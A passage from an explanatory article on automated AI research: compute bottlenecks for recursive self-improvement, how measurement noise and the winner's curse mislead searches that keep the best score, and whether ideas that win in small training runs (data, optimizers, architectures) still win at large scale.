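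Neither number deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not affect σ, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The assumption also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make their frontier estimate badly wrong.

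The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. In one robustness check, a different method of calculating compute prices reduced it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, better algorithms help little, because each new generation of models again raises the compute that experiments need. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. It adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is probably the best evidence against a strict bottleneck, although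 it is indirect. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of a rapid acceleration very seriously, call the evidence on compute mixed.

### What would a self-sustaining acceleration require?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a value of σ. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, and the paper calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It asks instead when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. In simplified form, the condition is

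(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale the last factor is about 6.5, so the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

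The recent figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be increasing, so an average over the whole period may understate the effect of the newest models. A shortage of compute for experiments would reduce that effect by limiting how much research a more capable AI can get done.

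Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up work whose results take little compute to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, more than it speeds up the design of architectures. But improving the parts that take little compute to test can save no more compute than those parts use, as with the tile-size kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up.

Cheap experiments do not guarantee steady progress either, apparently because good ideas can run short. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents found improvements to the same task cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand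 dollars per run.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note about the paper. In it, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute for experiments out of its model, so its conditions for an acceleration apply only if experiments are not the bottleneck.

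Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or replacing some of the people with AI labour. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

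## How does noise mislead a search that keeps the best score?

Suppose a laboratory has 700 ideas for improving a model and can test each with only one training run. Even if none of the ideas works, noise will make their scores differ, and one idea will rank first. A search that keeps the best score will adopt that idea and base its next proposals on it.

### Where score noise comes from

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much a model's validation loss varies with the initialisation (the random starting values of the parameters) and the order of the training data. The model had 300 million parameters and 200 million training tokens, and each condition was run five times. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. About two thirds of results usually lie within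 one standard deviation of their average.

If the variances of the two sources added, varying both would give a σ of about 0.0105, the square root of 0.0076² + 0.0072². The measured value is lower, although five runs are too few to be sure of the difference. The paper links its result to earlier findings that a small instability is enough to cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. Hardware can introduce such an instability. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and GPUs don't always add in the same order. Training can amplify these differences, so fixing the random seed may not make a run exactly repeatable.

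Researchers also can't look for a lucky seed and reuse it. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used ten seeds to produce ten initialisations and ten data orders, trained a model on every combination, then fine-tuned the models and measured how well each one generalised. A seed's score when it supplied both the initialisation and the data order predicted almost nothing about how its initialisation did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how its data order did with other initialisations (0.02). The experiment had only one run per combination, but the result suggests that luck depends on the pairing, so it may disappear if anything else about the recipe changes.

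Noise varies a great deal between set-ups. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, repeated runs of the same code have a σ of about 0.0014, roughly a sixth of the figure for the 300-million-parameter model. For models trained on randomly selected data, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations in average benchmark accuracy of 0.41 and 0.56 percentage points at 1.34 billion parameters, and 0.03 and 0.09 at 3.33 billion, each from three training seeds. Larger models may be less noisy, but with only three runs the true σ could easily be half or six times the estimate.

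Scores on individual benchmarks can be much less stable than an average of several. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initialisation changed. Accuracy can also fluctuate within a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints, or saved versions, of models with a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points.

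Finally, every test set is a finite sample. If a model answers half of all possible questions correctly, its score on 1,000 of them has a σ of about 1.6 points, and on 25 of them about 10 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", which arises because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because the questions stay the same. Data noise affects validation loss less because the loss is averaged over so many tokens (about ten million in the speedrun).

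### How many runs does a comparison need?

The usual remedy for noise is to repeat each run and average the results. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. When researchers compare a new recipe with the old one, both averages are noisy, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ√(2/n)

To limit false alarms, the researchers accept the new recipe only if the difference exceeds z₁ of these standard deviations. For a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, z₁ is 1.96. They also want a good chance of noticing a real improvement, so its true effect size, δ, has to lie some distance above that threshold. For an 80% chance, the distance is z₂ = 0.84 standard deviations. Together these requirements give

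δ = (z₁ + z₂) σ√(2/n), so n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²(σ/δ)²

Detecting an effect as large as the noise takes about 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting one half as large takes about 63. The number of runs grows with the square of σ/δ, the ratio of the noise to the effect, so it quadruples when the effect halves.

A search makes many comparisons, so each one needs stronger evidence. With a 5% error rate, 700 worthless ideas would produce about 35 false findings, half of them apparent improvements. The simplest correction divides the error rate by 700, which raises the critical value z₁ to 3.97.

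| True effect | Runs per recipe, one candidate | Runs per recipe, 700 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 12 |
| σ | 16 | 46 |
| σ/2 | 63 | 185 |
| σ/10 | 1,570 | 4,635 |

At $3 a run, training 700 candidates once each at 124 million parameters costs a little over $2,000. Training each candidate 46 times costs about $100,000, or $5.4 million at a billion parameters. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both the candidate and the baseline are noisy, but all 700 candidates share the same baseline. If the laboratory trains that baseline several hundred times, its average has almost no noise, and each candidate needs only about 23 runs.

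A speedrun entry from May 2026 shows how much the effect size matters. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of a project by three Yale students, describes a small change to attention that adds a correction to each head's output, with a strength the model learns. With 1,410 training steps, the average loss over ten runs was 3.28316 without the correction and 3.27865 with it. That difference is about three times the usual noise of 0.0014, so by the formula, two runs of each version would usually have been enough to detect it.

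The students used the gain to shorten training by 30 steps, which left their loss only 0.00076 below that of the previous record. *modded nanoGPT WR* gives a p-value of 0.0014 beside this difference, but that value matches a different test, of whether the new average is below the contest's limit of 3.28. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) Comparing the two records gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.1, and by the formula it would take about 44 runs of each to detect such a difference reliably. The record doesn't depend on that comparison, because the new code only had to be faster while staying under the limit. But a search that treated 0.00076 as an improvement in loss could easily have been following noise.

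### The winner's curse

Suppose again that 700 candidates are all worthless and each gets one run. The chance that a single score lies less than x standard deviations above the truth is Φ(x), the normal distribution function. The chance that all 700 do is

Φ(x)⁷⁰⁰

This probability reaches one half at x ≈ 3.1, which is also close to the average for the best score. In the speedrun, 3.1σ is about 0.0043, almost exactly the size of the students' real improvement at equal training length. With one run per idea, a search therefore couldn't distinguish the best of 700 useless ideas from an idea good enough to set a record.

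| Worthless candidates | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 700 | 3.1σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a search over a million of them can still find good ideas if those ideas improve the score by 10σ. If they improve it by only half of σ, the search is likely to pick candidates that scored well by luck.

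Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the paper's simulation results but kept the conclusion that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. They recommend a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards what was plausible before the test.

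To see how the adjustment works, suppose that the true effects of a laboratory's ideas average zero and have a standard deviation of τ. After one run, the best estimate of an idea's true effect is its measured effect multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is half of σ, the factor is one fifth. The best of 700 such ideas will appear to have an effect of about 3.5σ, but its true effect will average only 0.7σ. The winner is probably better than a random idea, but much less good than it looks. Without noise, the best idea would have had an effect of about 1.6σ, so the laboratory loses more than half of the possible gain to noise.

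The same assumptions indicate how to divide a fixed budget of 700 runs. If the laboratory tests k ideas n times each and keeps the best average, the winner's true effect is on average

e_k τ² / √(τ² + σ²/n)

where e_k is the average excess in the previous table, without the σ.

| Division of 700 runs | Winner's true effect if τ = σ/2 | Winner's true effect if τ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 700 ideas, 1 run each | 0.70σ | 5.6σ |
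| 175 ideas, 4 runs each | 0.95σ | 5.2σ |
| 70 ideas, 10 runs each | 1.00σ | 4.7σ |
| 28 ideas, 25 runs each | 0.93σ | 4.0σ |

When ideas differ by much more than the noise, the laboratory does best by trying as many as possible. When they differ by less, it does better by discarding nine tenths of its ideas untested and running the rest ten times each. This calculation assumes normally distributed effects. If a few ideas were very good and many were useless, it would be better to try more of them. A laboratory can do better than any row of the table by running every idea once and repeating only the promising ones.

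Noise does further damage when a search builds on its winners. If the current best program's recorded score is 3.1σ too high, a new program that is truly better by σ will replace it only if its own score is more than 2.1σ too high, which has about a 2% chance of happening. The search then appears to have run out of improvements because it is comparing good candidates with an inflated score. Running the current best program again and replacing its old score avoids this, and takes only a few extra runs.

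*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports this problem in a search that evolved pipelines in which small language models write and correct code. The search scored each pipeline once on 25 programming problems per generation, so solving one problem by luck added four points. Scores on the main benchmark fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs. After averaging, the best pipeline came from a different search than the one with the highest original score.

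Useless or harmful changes can also accumulate in a program that really has improved. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to reach a target loss in the fewest training steps. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had them remove components one at a time from their best recipe and re-tune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been making the recipe worse. These rounds took only about 5% of all runs.

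### EvoRank: one search that found noise and one that did not

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) ran the same kind of program search on two versions of a problem and checked the winning programs on a large amount of new data. The problem was to rank hotels in search results, using a public dataset from the travel company Expedia. The main measure was NDCG@10, which is 1 if the hotels that users booked or clicked are in the best possible order at the top of the list, and lower otherwise. The paper also scored rankings by bookings and revenue.

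Scoring each candidate meant training a ranking model made of decision trees, which took 5 to 40 seconds. To keep scoring this fast, the search used only 8,000 of the dataset's 399,000 queries and measured quality on about 1,600 of them. The noise comes mainly from the small number of queries. Repeating the training with new seeds would not remove it, because a candidate that happens to suit those 1,600 queries will suit them again.

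In the first campaign, the language model could rewrite only the training objective, the rule that determines how the ranking model learns from its mistakes. Scores rose steadily during the search, but on about 60,000 new queries the selected programs gained only 0.0004 to 0.0014, and the best evolved objective beat its starting point by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A random search with the same budget did at least as well. All of them did worse than LambdaMART, a standard ranking method, that had been given 40 rounds of ordinary tuning.

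Patel and Patel traced the failure to the small effects of individual components. Removing a single component from the evolved objectives changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, and mostly by less than 0.005. The measurement noise, given as the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, was 0.007 to 0.009, which corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.004. Even against this smaller figure, most components had too little effect for the search to evaluate them reliably.

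Adding expert knowledge to the language model's prompt did not improve results on new data. It did speed up two of three searches, which needed at most three iterations to match the best score from an entire random search, while searches without it needed 7 to 23. Detailed feedback about each candidate's behaviour made no measurable difference. Only increasing the number of test queries from 1,600 to 6,000 improved those results. It halved the noise, as the square-root rule predicts, and tripled the gain that held up on new data.

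For the second campaign, Patel and Patel let the search change the whole pipeline, including the features that describe each hotel, the choice of models and how they are combined. Before paying for any language model calls, they ran a test they call a headroom gate. They built one candidate by hand from published solutions to a 2013 competition on the same data, and required its gain to be more than 2.5 times the noise. If a competent person can't find an effect that stands out from the noise, a search that relies on the same noisy score probably won't detect one.

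The hand-built candidate gained 0.013 and passed the gate. Patel and Patel do not specify which measure of noise the gate used. The gain is less than 2.5 times the half-widths from the first campaign but more than 2.5 times the corresponding σ, so the threshold is less strict than it may sound.

Building the candidate also exposed errors that would have ruined the search. A hotel's past booking rate is a useful feature, but if the calculation includes the booking being predicted, the model can learn to recover the answer from the rate. This mistake reduced NDCG by 0.10 on the validation queries. The standard fix, which leaves each booking out of its own average, reduced it by 0.13, because the model could infer the missing value from the change in the average. Calculating the rates from separate groups of queries solved the problem.

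Each of the three searches in the second campaign ran for 50 iterations and cost about $10. The table compares their winners with the starting pipeline and with tuned LambdaMART, all trained on the small sample.

| Program | Score during selection | Score on new queries | Share of gain over the start that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pipeline | 0.4218 | 0.4222 | – |
| Tuned LambdaMART | 0.4330 | 0.4296 | 66% |
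| First search | 0.4356 | 0.4316 | 68% |
| Second search | 0.4359 | 0.4322 | 71% |
| Third search | 0.4398 | 0.4352 | 72% |

About 70% of the gains survived, and all three winners beat the tuned baseline. The best one beat it by 0.0057 (95% interval 0.0041 to 0.0073), though its lead in revenue was within the noise. Ordinary tuning lost about the same share of its apparent gain as program search did, because it also keeps the best of many noisy scores.

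The comparison changed again when Patel and Patel trained on the full dataset. A baseline re-tuned for the larger dataset scored 0.4544, beating an evolved pipeline that kept its old settings and scored 0.4490. With comparable settings, the pipeline scored 0.4619. As a late submission to the 2013 competition, it would have finished 20th of 340 teams, ten places above the re-tuned baseline. The prompt included lessons from the winning teams, so this is not a fair comparison with the original entrants.

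EvoRank is good evidence that noise can make a search look successful when it has found nothing. The evidence for the headroom gate is much weaker, because this workshop paper covers one dataset from 2013, with three runs per condition, and describes only one use of the gate before a search. The hand-built candidate came from solutions that people had already shown to work, and a laboratory exploring a new kind of architecture may have no such solutions. The feedback also changed between the two campaigns, and the second prompt included the gate's finding about which features were promising, although Patel and Patel write that only the search space differed. Their tests suggest that guidance matters little to what survives, so the main explanation is probably right.

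### What it costs to reduce noise

Repeating runs with new seeds is the most general remedy and, for large models, the most expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests whether training first on artificial data helps language models, reports mostly single runs. Its experiments at 3 billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and repeating them all once would cost around $27,000 by a rule-of-thumb estimate. The researchers therefore repeated only the setting that mattered most to their conclusions, with three seeds per method. The main benefit held up, but a smaller effect on the model's ability to retrieve text word for word appeared in two seeds and reversed in the third.

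Paired comparisons are much cheaper. If two models answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. When the scores have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − r)

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the required sample to a tenth. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that pairing can let researchers detect differences several times smaller, especially once repeated answers have reduced the prediction noise. Pairing by random seed is less promising because it works only if a lucky seed for the old recipe is also lucky for the new one. The experiment with ten initialisations and ten data orders gives little reason to expect that when an idea changes the architecture or the data.

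Larger test sets take more compute to run, though usually far less than more training, and they aren't more informative if the added questions are bad. Heineman and colleagues measured each benchmark's signal (how widely it spreads the scores of different models) and its noise (how much one model's score varies between its last few checkpoints). For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 16 selected subjects gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 of the subjects, and half of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratio.

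A smoother metric can improve the signal-to-noise ratio without extra training. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so a small model that fails nearly every problem can get closer to the right answers with almost no change in its score. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer. For models with a billion parameters, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, which contains programming tasks.

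However, the new metric may be less faithful to what researchers want, since a model could give more probability to the reference answer without solving more problems. *Physics of Language Models* warns that perplexity, a measure of prediction error closely related to validation loss, is an unreliable guide to capability by itself. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* compared 266 training runs that differed only in their seeds. At nearly the same held-out loss, the models still differed in how well they generalised after fine-tuning. A search that used only the loss would have rated them about equally.

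Averaging the scores of a run's last few checkpoints takes little extra compute, since training produces the checkpoints anyway. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two large models would do better. Averaging checkpoints at both sizes raised the share of correct predictions on their 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gain is modest because the same random seed affects all of a run's checkpoints. Checkpoints are more useful for identifying noisy benchmarks. Across benchmarks, variation between the last checkpoints closely tracked variation between initialisations (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86), so researchers can identify an unstable benchmark without doing ten training runs.

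### The speedrun's rule for records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, needs a rule for noise because a contestant could otherwise set a record by rerunning the same code until it got a lucky seed. *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, requires a new record to have a mean validation loss of at most 3.28, and contestants must submit enough runs to show this with a p-value below 0.01. If the true mean is one standard deviation below the limit, about ten runs have an 80% chance of passing. A run of the students' code takes 80 seconds on eight GPUs, so ten runs cost about $4, not counting the time to prepare the software. Ten runs of a billion-parameter model would cost about $1,700, and ten runs of a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $8 million.

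The students at Yale began with one run per idea, which was enough to reject about a third of the ideas, and gave most of the others eight runs. *modded nanoGPT WR* states that this procedure could not detect effects smaller than about one σ. That limit is slightly optimistic, since eight runs of each recipe would detect an effect of exactly one σ only about half the time.

For a while, contestants did not have to repeat their runs if they had only made the code faster without changing what the model learns. Records 22 to 25 used this exemption. A contestant's statistical analysis later found that records 23 and 24, and very probably the other two, had an average loss of about 3.281, just over the limit. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, thinks the cause was an earlier change he made to how the code converts some numbers to an 8-bit format, and he let the records stand. The shift in loss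 was smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs, so nobody could have noticed it from a single result.

The rule does not correct for the number of attempts. Someone who tried 100 recipes with a true loss of exactly 3.28 could expect one of them to pass. Parameter Golf, a similar contest that OpenAI ran for eight weeks, was stricter in two ways. Under its guide to *record submissions*, an entry had to beat the previous best by at least 0.005, also with a p-value below 0.01. That margin excludes most flukes, but also smaller real improvements. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the organisers also independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. A fresh run is a good defence against the winner's curse because the luck that helped select an entry does not carry over to it. Retraining an entry took at most ten minutes on eight GPUs and cost less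 than $3.

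## Do ideas that win in small training runs win in large ones?

Rerunning a winning idea shows whether its score was due to luck, but only at the model size used in the original test. In a search where each run costs $3, the models have 124 million parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes more than 260,000 times as much compute as one of those runs, and a different idea may be best at that size.

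### How a ranking can reverse

When a model and its training data grow together, the validation loss usually falls along a smooth curve towards a floor, since no model can predict every word of a text. The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible loss, and a power law often describes it well. Suppose that x is a run's compute relative to a small test run, and that two recipes have these reducible losses:

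A: 2.0 · x^(−0.10)

B: 2.2 · x^(−0.12)

At x = 1, B is 10% worse. The difference of 0.2 is about 24 times the σ of 0.0082 that random seeds caused in the 300-million-parameter model, so repeating the runs would only confirm that B loses. But B's loss falls faster, and the two recipes are equal when

x^0.02 = 2.2/2.0, so x = 1.1^50 ≈ 117

| Compute relative to the small run | Reducible loss of A | Reducible loss of B | Compute A needs to match B |
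|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.39 times B's |
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 0.61 times B's |
| 117 | 1.24 | 1.24 | the same |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 2.4 times B's |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 6.1 times B's |

The compute a training run needs grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so 117 times the compute means a model about 11 times as large. If the small run has 124 million parameters, B becomes the better idea at about 1.3 billion. A search that scores only small runs discards B, even though B is better for larger models.

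The crossing point depends heavily on the difference between the exponents. If they differed by 0.03 instead of 0.02, the curves would cross at 24 times the compute, and if they differed by 0.01, at nearly 14,000 times. If they were equal, the curves would never cross, and the small run's ranking would hold at every size. Whether an idea transfers depends largely on whether it changes the exponent or only the constant. Most published tests stop at 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, where the crossing in this example would be barely visible.

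### Training data

Choosing training data is the best-studied case. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, but stopped most of the repeat runs early. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, used about 820,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

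One study compared 25 datasets in pairs to test whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better model at a billion parameters. For models with 150 million parameters, this was true of about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the small models used roughly 2% of the compute. That is useful but far from exact, since the small models gave the wrong answer for about 60 of the 300 pairs.

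It is hard to know how many of those errors were real crossings. Even at a billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds could be 2 points on most tasks for some datasets. Magnusson and colleagues take the 80% as a sign that relatively few crossings occur, but also note that the trends they observed cross frequently. Both could be true if many of the datasets are almost equally good.

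The compute needed to predict a large model's results depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than some other tasks needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the models used to make them were nearly as large as the large model itself.

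Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that this kind of test uses the same training settings for every dataset, whereas in practice a laboratory chooses its data and then tunes the settings to suit them. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In their tests with a 125-million-parameter model, a popular dataset beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself, but lost to it when they slightly raised the learning rate.

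They explain such reversals with an approximation for a single training step. If g is the gradient of the training loss, g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, H describes how the validation loss curves and η is the learning rate, the validation loss changes by about

−η (g_val · g) + ½η² (gᵀHg)

The first term measures alignment, which is how well the training data push the model in the direction that helps on the validation data. The second is a penalty for curvature that grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose one dataset has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 100, and another has 0.9 and 50. The first dataset is better at learning rates below 0.004, and the second is better above that.

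Wang and colleagues propose training small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models perform poorly, but they are needed only to rank the datasets. In more than 20,000 training runs, they compared 23 datasets on small models and on larger ones, tuning the larger models' settings separately for each dataset. When the small models used standard learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. At very low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families of small model.

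This is an easy fix for a serious problem, but it probably works only for data. Training at a very low learning rate mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, which is a reasonable way to compare datasets but would reveal little about a new optimizer. Ten of the 23 datasets were variations on the Pile, which also supplied the validation text, and this may have made similarity especially informative. But the method also improved predictions on nearly all the other benchmarks. The largest target models had a billion parameters, and none of the runs repeated its data.

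Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found close agreement between small and large models without changing the learning rate. They trained models on ten datasets and compared the losses of small models with those of a 760-million-parameter model on six tests. The losses generally agreed well when the small models were trained with 175 times less compute. With 370 times less, they still agreed on four tests, but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both involve answering factual questions. The models trained with 370 times less compute had only 19 times fewer parameters than the large one.

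The ten datasets included distinctive sources such as Wikipedia, and large differences are easier to rank than small ones. In a harder test in the same paper, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select individual training examples for the large model. Small models of every size did better than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model had only a quarter of the large model's compute.

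### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's parameters during training, and for years most language models have used one called AdamW. Researchers have often claimed that a new optimizer reaches the same loss up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned every optimizer separately, including AdamW.

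Much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers disappeared when they were compared with a well-tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training twice as fast, so a new optimizer could appear to double the speed because nobody had tuned the old one. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of updating every number separately. Their speedup fell from about 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

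The length of training also affected the ranking. Muon was the best choice with up to four times the standard amount of data per parameter, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, did better with eight times. Comparing runs before they finish is also risky, because training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the rate falls.

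*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that optimizers that use only the sign of each update could beat AdamW on small models with large batches of data, but not on larger models. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS were far ahead, while Muon got worse as models grew. Wen and colleagues, in another careful comparison from the same year, found different winners at similar model sizes, with Muon ahead of MARS. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size and tuning.

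Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) think the advantage probably shrinks because the larger models are poorly tuned. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they adjusted the settings to the model's size, and Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the smallest model's settings, the advantage quickly disappeared.

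Small errors in the settings matter this much because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as Qiu and colleagues assume, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a change of about 40% in compute. Settings that raise the loss by 1.2% would reduce a 1.4-fold compute advantage to 1.1-fold.

Their explanation is persuasive because changing only the settings made the advantage vanish, but it doesn't prove that Wen and colleagues made this mistake. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their settings to larger models, and at 1.2 billion parameters their predicted settings for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find by searching. They also trained with larger batches. Before either study appeared, a company had used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Muon clearly works at that size, but this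 doesn't show how well AdamW would have done for the same money.

### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Qiu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate with the maximal update parameterization (μP), which makes each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is.

A layer multiplies each of its d inputs by a parameter and adds the results. AdamW changes each parameter by roughly η, the learning rate, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. One step therefore changes the output by about η × d. To keep this constant, η must be proportional to 1/d, so a layer eight times as wide needs one eighth of the learning rate. Other optimizers need other rules. For Muon, the learning rate should be proportional to

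√(outputs/inputs)

which stays the same when a layer's inputs and outputs grow together. When Qiu and colleagues gave Muon the rule for AdamW, its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

With the right scaling rule, such as μP, a laboratory can tune a small model and reuse its settings on a wider one without tuning again, which *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) calls zero-shot transfer. This can save a great deal of money, because dozens of trial runs at 70 billion parameters would be too expensive. It also makes comparisons between ideas fairer, since a new idea no longer loses at large scale just because its settings were wrong. But μP predicts only good settings, so even if a laboratory tuned two recipes perfectly at every size, the one that wins in the small run could still lose in the large one.

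The mathematics behind μP describes infinitely wide layers, and real layers can behave differently. For SOAP, the rule failed from the start of training, and for some other optimizers the best learning rate drifted as the model grew. Qiu and colleagues corrected both problems by dividing the matrices into blocks of fixed size or by directly limiting the size of each update. μP also assumes a fixed number of training steps, but larger models normally train for longer. Qiu and colleagues still got good results, but they warn against relying on the rule when width changes by more than a factor of ten, because a larger study found that it could set the learning rate much too high.

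The theory recommends keeping weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, constant across widths. In the experiments, however, the best value was proportional to 1/width, and getting this right mattered as much as getting the learning rate right. If an automated search invented a new optimizer, a person or program would have to derive the correct scaling rule before a test at a larger size was meaningful. Qiu and colleagues consider the derivation short, usually a few lines of algebra.

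### Architectures

Gains from a new architecture can grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute various inventions save at different scales. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

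They also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later improvements, including changes to how the model represents word order and keeps its internal values in a stable range. The modern version was better by nearly the same factor at every size. In terms of the earlier example, these improvements changed the constant, while the move from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical training compute for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that progress since the LSTM had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes whose benefits grow with size. The transformer was by far the larger, and the other was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. The improvements that help equally at every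 size together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

These figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The transformers tested had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. The two changes still accounted for most of the progress when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25%. But they acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as large transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

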